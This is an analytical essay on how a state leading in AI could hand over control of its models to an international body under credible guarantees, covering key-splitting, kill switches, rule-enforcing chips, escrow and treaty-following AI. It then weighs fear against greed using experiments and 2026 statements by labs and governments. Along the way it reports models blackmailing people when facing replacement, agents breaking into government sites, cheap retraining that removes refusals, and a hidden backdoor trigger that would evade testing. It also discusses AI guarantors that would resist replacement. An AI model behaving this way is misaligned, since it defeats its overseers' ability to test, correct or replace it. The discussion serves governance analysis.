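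In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret number, such as the key to an encrypted file, among several people. If any two of them should be able to recover the key, the person splitting it draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the height of the key, and gives each holder one point on the line. Any two holders can combine their points to find the line and the key, but one holder alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through a single point could cross the axis at any height. If recovery should take six holders, the person splitting the key uses a curve that takes six points to determine.

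With nine founders, six could open the weights, so the other eight would not need the United States, as Forethought intends. A former leader that wanted protection would have to be needed to open them. One simple way to do this is to encrypt the weights twice, with the former leader holding one key and the other members sharing the second.

How much this protects the former leader depends on how quickly the recipient could replace the model. Suppose the recipient needs both keys each time it starts the model, loses 8 for every month without it, and would take five months to train another. It would then lose 40 by breaking its promise. Together with the former leader's residual power of 30, this loss lets the recipient credibly promise up to 70. If better AI cut the delay to two months, the recipient would lose only 16 and could credibly promise at most 46, less than the 60 the former leader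 needs.

A computer also has to decrypt a model to run it, so whoever controls the computer might copy the weights. Some AI chips on sale in 2026 can shield a model from the people who operate the machine. But Aarne and Petrie (2025) warn in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that manufacturers design commercial protections to stop attackers weaker than governments, and skimp on security testing to release new chips quickly. No government seems to hold part of the key to a frontier model yet. If one did, the recipient could escape the arrangement by copying the weights while they were in use, or by training a new model and encrypting it without the former leader's key.

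### Switching off the data centres

Forethought also proposes fitting the project's data centres with kill switches that the leaders of all the founding countries could use. A former leader with such a switch could shut down the recipient's computers abroad as well as those in its own territory.

If a switch works by sending a stop signal, the recipient can easily defeat it by cutting the connection. A chip with an operating licence stops by itself unless it regularly receives a fresh digital signature, so cutting the connection turns it off. The former leader would punish a broken promise by declining to sign. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc of states could hold this power over much of the others' computing. They would not expect blocs to use it often, but it would help states that had fallen behind to bargain for a slower pace or a share of the technology.

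The former leader may not want to use its switch either. Its hospitals and armed forces might run on the recipient's models, and few governments would shut down those models over a cut in revenue. It would need a milder option, such as turning off a tenth of the chips for a month. Patell and Guest discuss an automatic version that, for a period agreed in advance, would lock or destroy key assets if it detected a broken promise. Their trigger is a surprise attack, which either side might try to fake or hide. A missed payment would be far easier to detect, though a machine could not settle a dispute about what counts as revenue.

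Giving more leaders a shutdown switch also increases the risk of accidents and blackmail. If any of nine leaders could shut the project down alone, and each had an independent 2 per cent chance of doing so wrongly in a given year, the yearly risk of a wrongful shutdown would be about 17 per cent.

Nobody appears to have built shared switches of this kind for AI. The nearest precedent Patell and Guest find is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents people from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Governments can therefore lock dangerous machines, but this lock restrains individual officers, and the government that owns the weapon can always open it. A former leader's switch would have to work against the owner of the building, who could rewire it or bring in other chips.

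### Chips that enforce the rules

Aarne and Petrie, writing for ARIA, a British government research agency, propose a more general device. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, which would check what the chip was doing and could block any computation that broke the agreed rules. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would disable itself. It would accept new rules only with the digital signatures of all the approving states, or of a large majority.

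If the former leader were one of the states whose signatures were required to change the chips' rules, its veto would no longer depend on the council's respect for procedure. The council could announce a new rule without that signature, but the chips would keep applying the old one.

Such chips could be most useful against exclusion. A rule might prevent the project from deploying a new model until it had shared the model with the former leader, whose own protected chips would run it in private. The former leader could not extract the weights, and nobody could take the model back. Aarne and Petrie think that it would be hard to enforce sharing through chips without a trusted third party, so the project would probably have to be made to share by other kinds of pressure. Redistribution and punishment are much harder to prevent with chips, which cannot detect how a council divides its profits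 or whether a prosecutor has reopened an old case. Aarne and Petrie note that it would be difficult even to detect from a chip whether it was steering a drone.

Aarne and Petrie would also make each set of rules expire, perhaps after a month at first, so that everyone had to install corrections. If the states could not agree on the next set, every chip would lock, so any one state could threaten to block agreement to extract concessions from the others. One remedy is a permanent set of basic rules to which the chips would return, which Aarne and Petrie compare to a bill of rights. A former leader could ask for these rules to include the right to go on running every model it had handed over, which would set a minimum on the power it kept. Aarne and Petrie expect permanent rules to be very hard to build into early versions.

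Open designs exist for some of the parts, but not for the complete device. In February 2026 Patell and Guest cited an estimate that it might still need several years of development. Once it was in use, the main danger would be that a member secretly bypassed the lock, freed its own chips, and then refused to sign new rules, which would shut down everyone else's chips. Aarne and Petrie concede that this possibility alone might make such an agreement unacceptable to important states. They lean towards chips that only report violations, because the other members could then respond at once by dropping their own restrictions.

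This advice does not help a leader that has already handed over its AI, as their small model shows. Two rival blocs each value the agreement at 1, victory in an unrestricted race at 1.5, and defeat or catastrophe at 0. If a race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, a bloc gains by breaking the agreement only if its chance of winning a race that avoids catastrophe is above about 74 per cent, since 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.74 is roughly 1. Equals who detect cheating quickly would each have a chance nearer 50 per cent, so the agreement holds. But a recipient that cheats a disarmed leader is almost certain to win, so it gets about 1.35 by cheating and 1 by keeping its word.

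### A copy in escrow

Besides a deposit from the recipient, a third party could hold copies of the recipient's newest weights and training methods, and give them to the former leader if the recipient broke its promise. Companies that depend on a supplier's software sometimes have a similar arrangement, in which an agent keeps a copy of the code and releases it if the supplier goes bankrupt.

This would raise the former leader's residual power, because the leader could restart from the frontier instead of from its own old models. If that raised what it could secure by itself from 30 to 50, a promise of 60 would be credible if the recipient stood to lose only 10 by breaking it. No such arrangement between governments seems to exist. The recipient would have to deposit every new model, since an old copy soon loses its value, and it might raid or bribe the agent before breaking its word. The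 other members would worry that a false accusation could put the former leader back in the race.

Patell and Guest suggest that the holder of an ordinary deposit could return it a fixed number of years after AI reached a specified level. This would give the weaker side a period of relative safety in which to negotiate a better arrangement, though it would not protect anyone forever.

### Writing the former leader's rights into the AI

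Developers already train their models to follow published documents, called model specifications or constitutions, that describe how the models should behave. Patell and Guest suggest adding respect for other countries' sovereignty to the specifications of American models. A treaty could likewise require the recipient's specifications to include respect for a former leader's rights. The recipient's models would then refuse, for example, to help plan the seizure of the former leader's data centres or to design a weapon that could disable its nuclear forces.

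Such a rule would matter more as AI took over the work of the recipient's officials. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article on how AI could help states keep their agreements, notes that human staff may be reluctant to break a treaty because they think it wrong or fear sanctions, prosecution or the end of their careers. They can also leak what they know. AI that is loyal only to its employer is not restrained in these ways. The article cites experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did. A former leader that relies on the council's staff to refuse unlawful orders would lose that protection if the staff were obedient AI systems.

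No developer seems to have written a particular state's treaty rights into a model's specification. The closest case may be Defense Llama, which the American company Scale AI marketed as a military model trained partly on the laws of war. Such training is also easy to undo. Patell and Guest cite research showing that anyone with the weights can cheaply retrain a model to drop its refusals. They suggest audits whenever someone removes a protection, tight limits on who can use the unprotected versions, and a public procedure for changing the specification. These measures would slow the recipient down, but the recipient itself would apply them. Chips that ran only approved versions of a model would be harder to get around.

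### AI that upholds the treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents that carry out a government's instructions unless doing so would breach a treaty it has signed. It argues that they could make promises to share the benefits of AI "nearly irrevocable". The agents would have to interpret the treaty, either by the general rules of international law or with the help of a special tribunal. The former leader would care a great deal about who appointed the tribunal's judges.

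An agent that will not break a treaty does not stop others from breaking it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) go further in *AGI and Lock-in*, arguing that parties with different values could jointly design AI systems that embody a compromise between them and give those systems enough power, including military power, to enforce it.

In a handover, the two sides would first agree on terms and train AI systems to understand and uphold them. Both would test the systems. The leader would then have the systems guard its weights and data centres. If the council later tried to cut the former leader's share, the systems would block the payment to the other members. They would also resist if the council tried to replace them.

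The designers of such a guarantor would give it an interest in the promise, and it would be hard to bribe. It would also not retire, whereas the promises to Poland's communists weakened as other people came to power. Finnveden and colleagues describe how it could keep its aims from drifting. The institution would store many copies of the original system and correct errors in them. For a difficult case, it would start several fresh copies, give each a different summary of the facts, and compare their judgements. Copies with less experience would supervise those that had learned more. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, Finnveden and colleagues think it could pursue its aims for at least millions of years.

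No such system exists in 2026. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that it will become feasible after AGI, and they describe the problem of giving AI reliable aims as unsolved. Neither the council nor the former leader could change the system unless its designers had left them a way to. Both would in effect have handed control to the AI and would depend on it to keep the promise.

### Building the devices in time

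Each device has to work before the recipient is strong enough to do without it, and before the leader loses the power to insist on it. AI that can enforce a treaty may arrive at the same time as the power shift the leader fears. Rule-enforcing chips might arrive sooner, but the American lead is only about seven months. Even then, the world would still be full of ordinary chips. Aarne and Petrie propose that an international body register these, but a recipient with a large secret stock of them could ignore the rules on its other chips.

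The leader could wait, or hand over only what the available devices can protect. Finnveden and colleagues add that an institution's founders could start with arrangements likely to last a few decades and use that time to strengthen them. This works for a former leader only if the recipient still wants stronger protections later. The recipient might, since small members of the council also have reason to fear a future majority.

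### Relying on AI that may not follow its instructions

The evidence from 2026 is discouraging. Anthropic did not consider Claude reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and an AI that enforced a treaty by force would be an autonomous weapon. OpenAI's agents broke into government sites, which is behavior a specification should prevent. *Treaty-Following AI* also cites earlier tests in which leading models that faced replacement blackmailed people or leaked sensitive information, often against direct instructions.

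Even rare failures matter if the recipient can keep trying. Suppose a model refuses 99 per cent of requests to help break the treaty, and each attempt is independent. The recipient then has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

But an imperfect device can still be useful if it makes breaking the promise hard or risky enough to discourage it. For example, 100 failed attempts would leave records that an inspector or a whistleblower might find. Finnveden and colleagues also argue that AI could eventually be more trustworthy than officials, because engineers could test it in thousands of simulated crises, examine its internal workings, and have many copies vote on each decision. They cannot do this with officials. The argument seems plausible in the long run, but it does not help a leader deciding now whether to hand over its AI.

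### Checking the devices

A former leader would need to know that the recipient's AI respects the leader's rights and that the recipient has no other AI hidden. The second is harder to establish because it may require tracking large numbers of chips across many countries.

Testing the known systems is difficult too. The tests that Finnveden and colleagues describe work best when the testers are at least as capable as the system they test, and a former leader that has stopped building AI will fall behind. Testers also cannot simulate every situation. For example, a disloyal system could behave well until it recognised the factors of a very large number, which the testers could not work out. A recipient could plant such a signal, because it would choose the number and know its factors. Every new generation of AI would need checking again. Patell and Guest consider a rule that each system may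 only help build successors with the same guarantee, but they expect this to be even harder than steering a single system.

The best time to check is therefore before the handover, while the leader's own AI is still the strongest. For hardware, Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs each design a processor, and that the device lock itself whenever the two processors' outputs differ. The former leader could then trust the device as long as it trusted the processor its own bloc had designed. Aarne and Petrie also suggest examining a random sample of finished devices in detail. If inspectors tested one in every thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 sabotaged chips. That might deter a recipient from sabotaging chips on a large scale, but a single sabotaged chip might be enough to steal a model.

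### Promises that nobody can correct

If the recipient cannot break a promise, it may also be unable to improve it. With machines enforcing the treaty, the other members could not reopen the clause on the leader's share, even if AI brought in far more than anyone had expected. An error in the training or a careless phrase in the treaty would last as long as the system did. Patell and Guest warn that fixing an AI's aims across generations means suppressing the ability to change them, an ability many researchers consider essential for preventing accidents. The same technique could lock in bad principles. The other members might reasonably fear such a system more than the leader fears a broken promise.

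A former leader that can block changes to the treaty could still agree to them in return for payment. If a correction would save the other members 20 and cost the former leader 5, they should be able to agree on a payment between 5 and 20. But if every member could block changes, several might demand payment, and the correction could fail. Finnveden and colleagues suggest institutions that resist all changes except those made through a few approved processes, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. The former leader would object if the approved votes were the council's own.

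The parties could also lock in fewer guarantees. Access to models and protection from attack probably need fewer corrections than a share of revenue, because their fairness depends less on how rich AI makes everyone. A time limit would let later governments fix mistakes, but it could also leave the former leader exposed, as white Zimbabweans were once their guarantees expired.

Aarne and Petrie describe another compromise, in which the rules on a chip can become more permissive but never stricter. A recipient could relax the limits on the former leader's AI as trust grew, but could not impose new ones. It also could not tighten the rules for anyone if AI proved more dangerous than the negotiators expected.

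## Is the leader's reluctance fear or greed?

A credible guarantee would persuade some leaders to hand over control of AI, but not others. A leader may refuse out of *fear* that the recipient will mistreat it afterwards, and a sufficient guarantee of its present security would remove this reluctance. It may also refuse out of *greed*, meaning that it wants the further gains of keeping its lead and would still want them under such a guarantee. Both terms come from experiments on cooperation and imply no moral judgment. A government that wants to stay ahead so that it can pay for hospitals counts as greedy here.

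### What a refusal reveals

In the running example, the leader has 60 without a handover and could secure 30 by itself after one. Suppose that 40 of the 60 is its present security and the other 20 is what dominance would add. A leader that wants only security will accept any credible promise worth at least 40, while one that also wants dominance will accept nothing less than 60.

If the recipient would lose nothing by breaking its word, it can credibly promise at most 30, and both the fearful and the greedy leader refuse. If it would lose 15, it can credibly promise up to 45, and only one of them refuses.

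| Largest credible promise | Leader that wants only security | Leader that also wants dominance |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Refuses | Refuses |
| 45 | Accepts | Refuses |
| 60 | Accepts | Accepts |

A leader's motive cannot be inferred from refusing a weak guarantee or accepting a very strong one. The leader's response when the guarantee improves from 30 to 45 is more useful evidence. Negotiators who could make a promise of 60 credible would not need to know the motive.

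In practice, a refusal of 45 would still leave some doubt. Suppose an observer thinks the leader is equally likely to want only security or to want dominance too. Suppose also that every leader that wants dominance refuses 45, and that three in ten of those that want only security also refuse, because they doubt the guarantee or object to something else in the treaty. The refusal then raises the chance that the leader wants dominance from 50 per cent to about 77 per cent.

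The makeup of the guarantee also matters. If the guarantee of 45 consisted of 20 in protection and 25 in money, a leader that cared only about its security would refuse it, and an observer might wrongly call that leader greedy.

Money could satisfy a greedy leader that wanted dominance for the income. But a leader that wanted to be stronger than everyone else would refuse even a promise of 70, because the handover would make the recipient the strongest.

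A leader that wants dominance also has a reason to claim that it is afraid, since the claim sounds more respectable and may bring better terms. If the others then improve the guarantee, the leader can claim there is a new danger. The others could try to prevent this by asking the leader beforehand what guarantee would be enough. But when Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead they needed, they had no clear figure, and a leader that cannot answer that question probably could not say what guarantee it needs either.

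### Experiments that separate the motives

An experimenter, unlike a negotiator, can give people a guarantee they fully believe and watch what they do. Dawes, Orbell and colleagues did this with groups of seven people (*Organizing Groups for Collective Action*, 1986). Each person got $5 and could keep it or give it to the group. If enough people gave (three in some groups, five in others), everyone received a $10 bonus, including those who had given nothing. The players could not talk to each other.

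A player in this game has two reasons to keep the $5. If too few others give, a player who gives loses the money for nothing, which Dawes and colleagues call being "suckered". If enough others give, a player who kept the money ends up with $15 and the givers with $10. In one version, they removed the danger of being suckered by refunding the givers if the group failed. In another, they removed the reward for free riding by making everyone pay if the group succeeded.

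| | Ordinary game | Refund if the group fails | Everyone pays if the group succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player gave, group succeeded | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Player gave, group failed | $0 | $5 | $0 |
| Player kept, group succeeded | $15 | $15 | $10 |
| Player kept, group failed | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Share of players who gave | about 51% | about 58% | about 87% |

Removing greed through compulsory payment made a large difference, while removing fear through a refund made little. Dawes and colleagues explain that a refund partly undermines its own effect, because a player who expects it to persuade the others to contribute also expects the group to succeed without his or her money. This makes free riding more attractive. Compulsory payment does not have this problem.

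The result separates fear from greed less cleanly than the labels suggest. A player's fear depends largely on how greedy they expect the others to be. Players who knew that nobody could profit from keeping the money probably also expected more of the others to give, so the compulsory version may have reduced fear as well as greed.

Later studies found a somewhat larger role for fear. In a similar 1989 comparison, Amnon Rapoport and Dalit Eshed-Levy found that both motives reduced giving but greed mattered more. The same year, Mark Isaac, David Schmidtz and James Walker found that a refund helped groups reach their target, although some members still tried to get by with the smallest contribution they could. T. K. Ahn and colleagues (2001) varied the payoffs in a two-person game played once and found that the size of the possible loss and the size of the temptation both helped predict who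 would cooperate.

List and Lucking-Riley (2002) tested refunds outside the laboratory. They wrote to 3,000 households asking for money to buy computers for a university, and promised some of them a refund if the campaign missed its target. The promise raised contributions by about 20 per cent. Telling households that the university already had 67 per cent of the money, rather than 10 per cent, raised contributions almost sixfold. Donors seem to have cared more about whether others had already committed money than about getting their own back.

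These experiments are probably better evidence of how guarantees work than of what governments want. In the game of Dawes and colleagues, the possible loss and the possible extra gain were both $5. A state that hands over its AI may risk its survival, and people who don't mind losing $5 may react very differently to that. The players were also equals who faced the same choice, whereas in a handover one state would give up far more than the rest.

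The refund was also credible, because the players had no reason to doubt the experimenter. A leader in AI has no guarantor it can trust as much. If a perfect guarantee against loss raised giving by only seven percentage points, a doubtful one might raise it even less, at least among people who are also tempted by the gain.

Governments are groups, and a 2003 review of 130 comparisons by Tim Wildschut and colleagues found that groups were generally more competitive with each other in laboratory games than individuals were. The usual explanations involve both fear and greed, since members expect the other group to be hostile and encourage each other to put their own group's interest first. Laboratory results from individuals may therefore overstate how readily states would cooperate, whichever motive is stronger.

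### Security-seeking and greedy states

The international relations scholar Charles Glaser draws a similar distinction in *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010). Security-seeking states want to keep what they have, while greedy states would spend resources or take risks to expand even if they were already safe. A state can be both greedy and insecure. But a security-seeking state may arm, race or even attack out of fear, so its behaviour can look the same as a greedy state's.

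Glaser argues that a security-seeking state can sometimes reveal its motive by restraining itself in ways that a greedy state would not accept. For example, it might buy weapons that defend its territory but are of little use for taking someone else's. This signal works only if an observer can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. That seems hard with frontier AI, since a model that finds flaws in a country's own software can also find them in other people's.

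Whether a race for AI can be stopped may depend on which kind of state is in it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) criticise the argument that the United States must race to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly every mental task. They accept its premises that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are well-informed and rational, but argue that racing would still be disastrous. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the data centres before that happened. An AI strong enough to defeat a superpower's army would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. And whoever controlled it inside the United States would have more power than democratic checks could contain.

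Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side most wants both to hold back, and races only if it expects the other to race.

Suppose a state values mutual restraint at 4, racing while the other holds back at 3, a race between both at 2, and holding back while the other races at 1. If it thinks the other side will hold back with probability *q*, restraint is worth 1 + 3*q* and racing is worth 2 + *q*, so it should hold back if *q* is at least one half. If the state instead values racing while the other holds back at 4 and mutual restraint at 3, with the other two values unchanged, restraint is worth 1 + 2*q* and racing is worth 2 + 2*q*. It then races however much it trusts the other side.

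A fearful state and a greedy state differ only in whether they prefer mutual restraint to winning, and Katzke and Futerman partly assume the answer. They model states as acting "primarily to prevent threats to their survival", because advocates of racing justify it by fear of an adversary rather than a wish for hegemony. This is a fair way to criticise those advocates, but it leaves open whether the states are actually motivated by fear, which a recipient would need to know.

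Whether a state prefers winning the race to mutual restraint depends on its beliefs as well as its motives. A greedy state would prefer restraint if it thought the winner would probably lose control of its own AI. A state that wanted only security, but thought this danger was exaggerated, might prefer to win because nobody could threaten it after that.

A trust dilemma is also easier to solve than the commitment problem in a handover. Katzke and Futerman recommend an agreement not to build superintelligence, backed by inspections. In a trust dilemma, it is enough for inspectors to show each state that the other is not building it. After a handover, the former leader would need to know how the council that controls the AI it handed over will vote next year, which inspectors cannot show. Katzke and Futerman also note that a state can keep a general lead in technology without racing for superintelligence.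 A security-seeking leader that was offered an inspected agreement would therefore have little reason to prefer a handover.

### Elites that block change

Elites sometimes refuse changes that would make their whole country richer, as in Acemoglu's story of the ruler who will not step down. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006), Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites block a new technology or institution when it would weaken their hold on power. An elite that would lose income but keep its power has little reason to object, because it can use that power to compensate itself.

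On this account, an elite is most likely to block change when its position is moderately secure. If it faces strong competitors, it will probably lose power unless it modernises. If its position is completely secure, modernisation does not threaten it. Acemoglu and Robinson contrast Britain and Germany, whose elites accepted industrialisation, with Russia and Austria-Hungary, whose rulers obstructed railways and factories in the early nineteenth century. A foreign threat can change an elite's mind, as happened in Russia after its defeat in the Crimean War.

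The point about competition seems to apply to a leader in AI. A leader that expects rivals to catch up loses little by handing over control, which helps explain why the United States accepted smaller voting rights in Intelsat. The point about unassailable elites does not apply, because a handover takes control away from even a secure leader.

Acemoglu and Robinson's elites do not fit neatly under fear or greed. They are greedy by the definition used here, because they want future income, which goes beyond present security. But they would give up power for a pension that nobody could cancel, so in the running example they are the leaders who would accept 60. An elite that enjoyed ruling for its own sake would refuse the pension.

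### Fear of the recipient and fear of an outsider

Even a leader that wants only security may fear the recipient, or it may trust the recipient completely but fear that a rival outside the treaty will overtake them all.

Suppose the recipient can credibly promise the leader 45, but the leader will have only 10 if an outsider takes the lead in AI after the handover. A leader that needs 40 will accept only if the chance of an outsider taking the lead is no more than one in seven, since 45 × 6/7 + 10 × 1/7 is 40. (The 40 already allows for the chance that the outsider overtakes a leader that keeps its AI.) If the chance is 20 per cent, the handover is worth 38 and the leader refuses. Larger fines or deposits from the recipient would not help much, because the leader is worried about the outsider.

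The members could bring the outsider into the treaty, but that would give it a seat on the council, and a hostile member may not care how the council treats the former leader. If adding the outsider reduced the recipient's loss from cheating from 15 to 5, the largest credible promise would fall from 45 to 35, and the leader would refuse again. For the United States, China is the main candidate for both the capable rival outside the treaty and the hostile member on the council.

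The alternative is to hold the outsider back, for instance by denying it advanced chips. This reassures the leader, but it gives the outsider less reason to join, and a leader that wanted dominance would do the same.

Companies have the same problem. An American laboratory that slowed down to please a regulator might lose its customers to another American laboratory long before a Chinese one caught up.

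### Reasons that are neither fear nor greed

A leader may think the recipient would run the AI badly. An international body might be slow to fix a security flaw, let spies copy the weights, or appoint engineers by nationality. Suppose a leader wants only security and believes there is a 20 per cent chance that the recipient will cause a disaster, leaving everyone with nothing. A promise of 45 is then worth 36 to it, and it refuses. The leader does not expect the recipient to break its word, so a stronger guarantee would not help. It would want evidence of competence instead, such as a trial period in which the recipient ran less dangerous models.

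Some leaders also believe they are the best stewards of the technology. Amodei's account of why he founded Anthropic is close to this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that a company that builds AI carefully can induce others to copy its practices, and that this works better if the company is in the lead. This view gives a leader an unselfish reason to stay ahead. It is also very convenient for someone already ahead, who may be unable to tell how much of its appeal comes from that.

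A steward and a profit-seeker should respond differently to some offers. A steward would probably give up income before it gave up control over safety decisions, while a company that mainly wanted income would sooner give up the control. If the recipient agreed to adopt the leader's safety methods and employ its engineers, it might win over a leader that sincerely doubted the recipient's competence.

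A leader might also object to having a single controller at all. In *People must remain in control of the future*, an OpenAI essay of 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue that commercial competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". Someone who believes this would oppose a handover to any body, even one that would treat the leader perfectly. Large competing companies also have an interest in believing it.

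### What companies said in 2026

In 2026, nobody offered a leader in AI guarantees in exchange for handing over control, so leaders' statements that year were mostly about slowing down. Those statements still show what leaders claim to be worried about.

In February Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models require. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. This exception reflects fear of being overtaken, though a company worried only about sales might well have written the same one.

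At the end of July, employees of the leading laboratories published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In it, they ask the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The signers want to be able to slow down if it ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). By the following day the letter had 1,224 signatures, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it, according to thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

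The letter fits a trust dilemma, since people who want to slow down but do not trust their competitors to do the same would ask for such tools. But signing it committed no company to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the more pessimistic model in its headline. If the labs were in a prisoner's dilemma, tools that only let them observe each other would not be enough, and somebody would also have to punish the ones that sped up.

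In September Amodei proposed three steps. Laboratories would admit outside evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on limits to the speed of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, because the other two steps depend on other people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". That phrase covers both greed for commercial advantage and fear of losing the national lead. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also argued that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, and he backed restrictions on chips for China.

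Critics questioned both the claim about China and the motives of the person making it. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei, its chief executive, wanted to slow down, and was preparing to go public.

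Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, which had fallen behind Anthropic and OpenAI, took a different view. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, since Meta had delayed a model on its own. His statement expresses no fear of competitors. A company that is behind may also see less to gain from a rule that keeps companies in their current order.

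On 30 November Anthropic went a little further. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model and an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. The same day, OpenAI called for common standards so that companies that take more time over safety do not fall behind. It said that its pause in September had put it at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI's stated worry is therefore that a rival will gain from its restraint, which is the fear of being suckered.

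In his November essay, Amodei also rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

If everyone paused together, only the worry about authoritarian states would disappear. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi therefore wants Amodei to answer a question from another blogger, Scott Alexander, about whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included all relevant parties. This is nearly the same test as raising the guarantee from 30 to 45, because both remove the fear of an outsider and show what reluctance remains. thezvi presumes that Amodei would still say no.

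Refusing a pause would not prove greed, however, because Amodei could still want the medical benefits it would delay, and those would go mostly to other people. A handover is a better test on this point, because a competent recipient would keep developing the medicines. If Amodei still refused, the remaining reasons would be his belief that Anthropic would build AI more safely than the recipient, and Anthropic's loss of income and influence.

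### What governments said

President Trump rejected the September proposals, telling reporters in Ireland that "We're leading China in AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI, wins" (WYSO, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). This comes closer to greed than anything the companies said, since Trump describes the lead as a prize. It could also express fear, because it implies that everyone else loses. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, expressed only fear when he defended the same position, warning that the United States would "lose the race to China" if Congress rushed to regulate.

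David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, questioned the companies' motives for wanting to slow down. He told them to slow down if their unreleased models scared them, and to stop pretending that they needed permission or that their motive was "purely altruistic". He said they faced huge liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. On this reading, a company slows down out of self-interest, so its restraint doesn't prove good motives, just as racing doesn't prove bad ones.

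Chinese officials and state media saw greed in the proposal to slow down. The foreign ministry criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'*. The *Global Times*, a state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve American hegemony and exclude China from AI governance, as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The plan gave them some grounds, because it combined a slowdown with limits on China's access to chips, but an American leader that wanted only security might have proposed the same combination.

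### Why stated motives are weak evidence

Almost all of these statements fit either motive. Whether a leader fears being overtaken or wants to dominate, it will say that it cannot slow down while a rival continues, and it will offer to slow down if everyone else does. A leader that expects the others to refuse can make this offer without having to slow down. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, makes this complaint about a pledge Anthropic gave in June, which applied only if every rival did the same.

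Speakers also choose their words for their audience. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, mentioned a delay of more than a month in training its next large model. The prospectus listed the delay as a risk to investors, next to a warning that safety measures could slow the company's progress relative to competitors. Five weeks later, the company publicly presented a delay as an example of responsible behaviour. The prospectus is probably the better evidence, because a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors.

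Leaders' sacrifices are better evidence of their motives than their explanations, but the sacrifices made in 2026 are hard to measure. Six weeks is about a fifth of the American lead over China, and a company that cared only about winning might not have given up that time. But outsiders saw neither the original date nor the plan behind it, as Tech Trenches points out, and smaller experiments continued during the pause, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the day of the announcement. The rise does not show that investors welcomed the delay, because an index was adding the company that day, which forces some funds to buy, but they evidently did not see it as a great loss.

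Anthropic had given up more time earlier in the year by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost the company a significant part of its several-month lead. This is better evidence of a motive other than greed, although fear of liability could also explain the delay.

Anthropic will wait 14 days on its own before using a new frontier model to build the next one, but it wants Congress to make every frontier laboratory wait 60 to 90 days. Much of its reluctance to wait longer therefore seems to come from fear of its competitors, since it says it would accept four to six times the delay if they had to do the same. This resembles the experiment in which far more people gave once everyone had to pay.

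However, a rule that delays every company equally keeps the leader ahead, so a greedy leader could support it too. Only a rule that narrowed the gap would distinguish fear from greed, for example by making the company with the strongest model wait longest, or share the model with an evaluator that could pass on its methods. One small hint of how companies might react is thezvi's report that the laboratories have not given outside evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. They may fear that secrets will leak to a less careful rival, or they may simply want to protect their profits.
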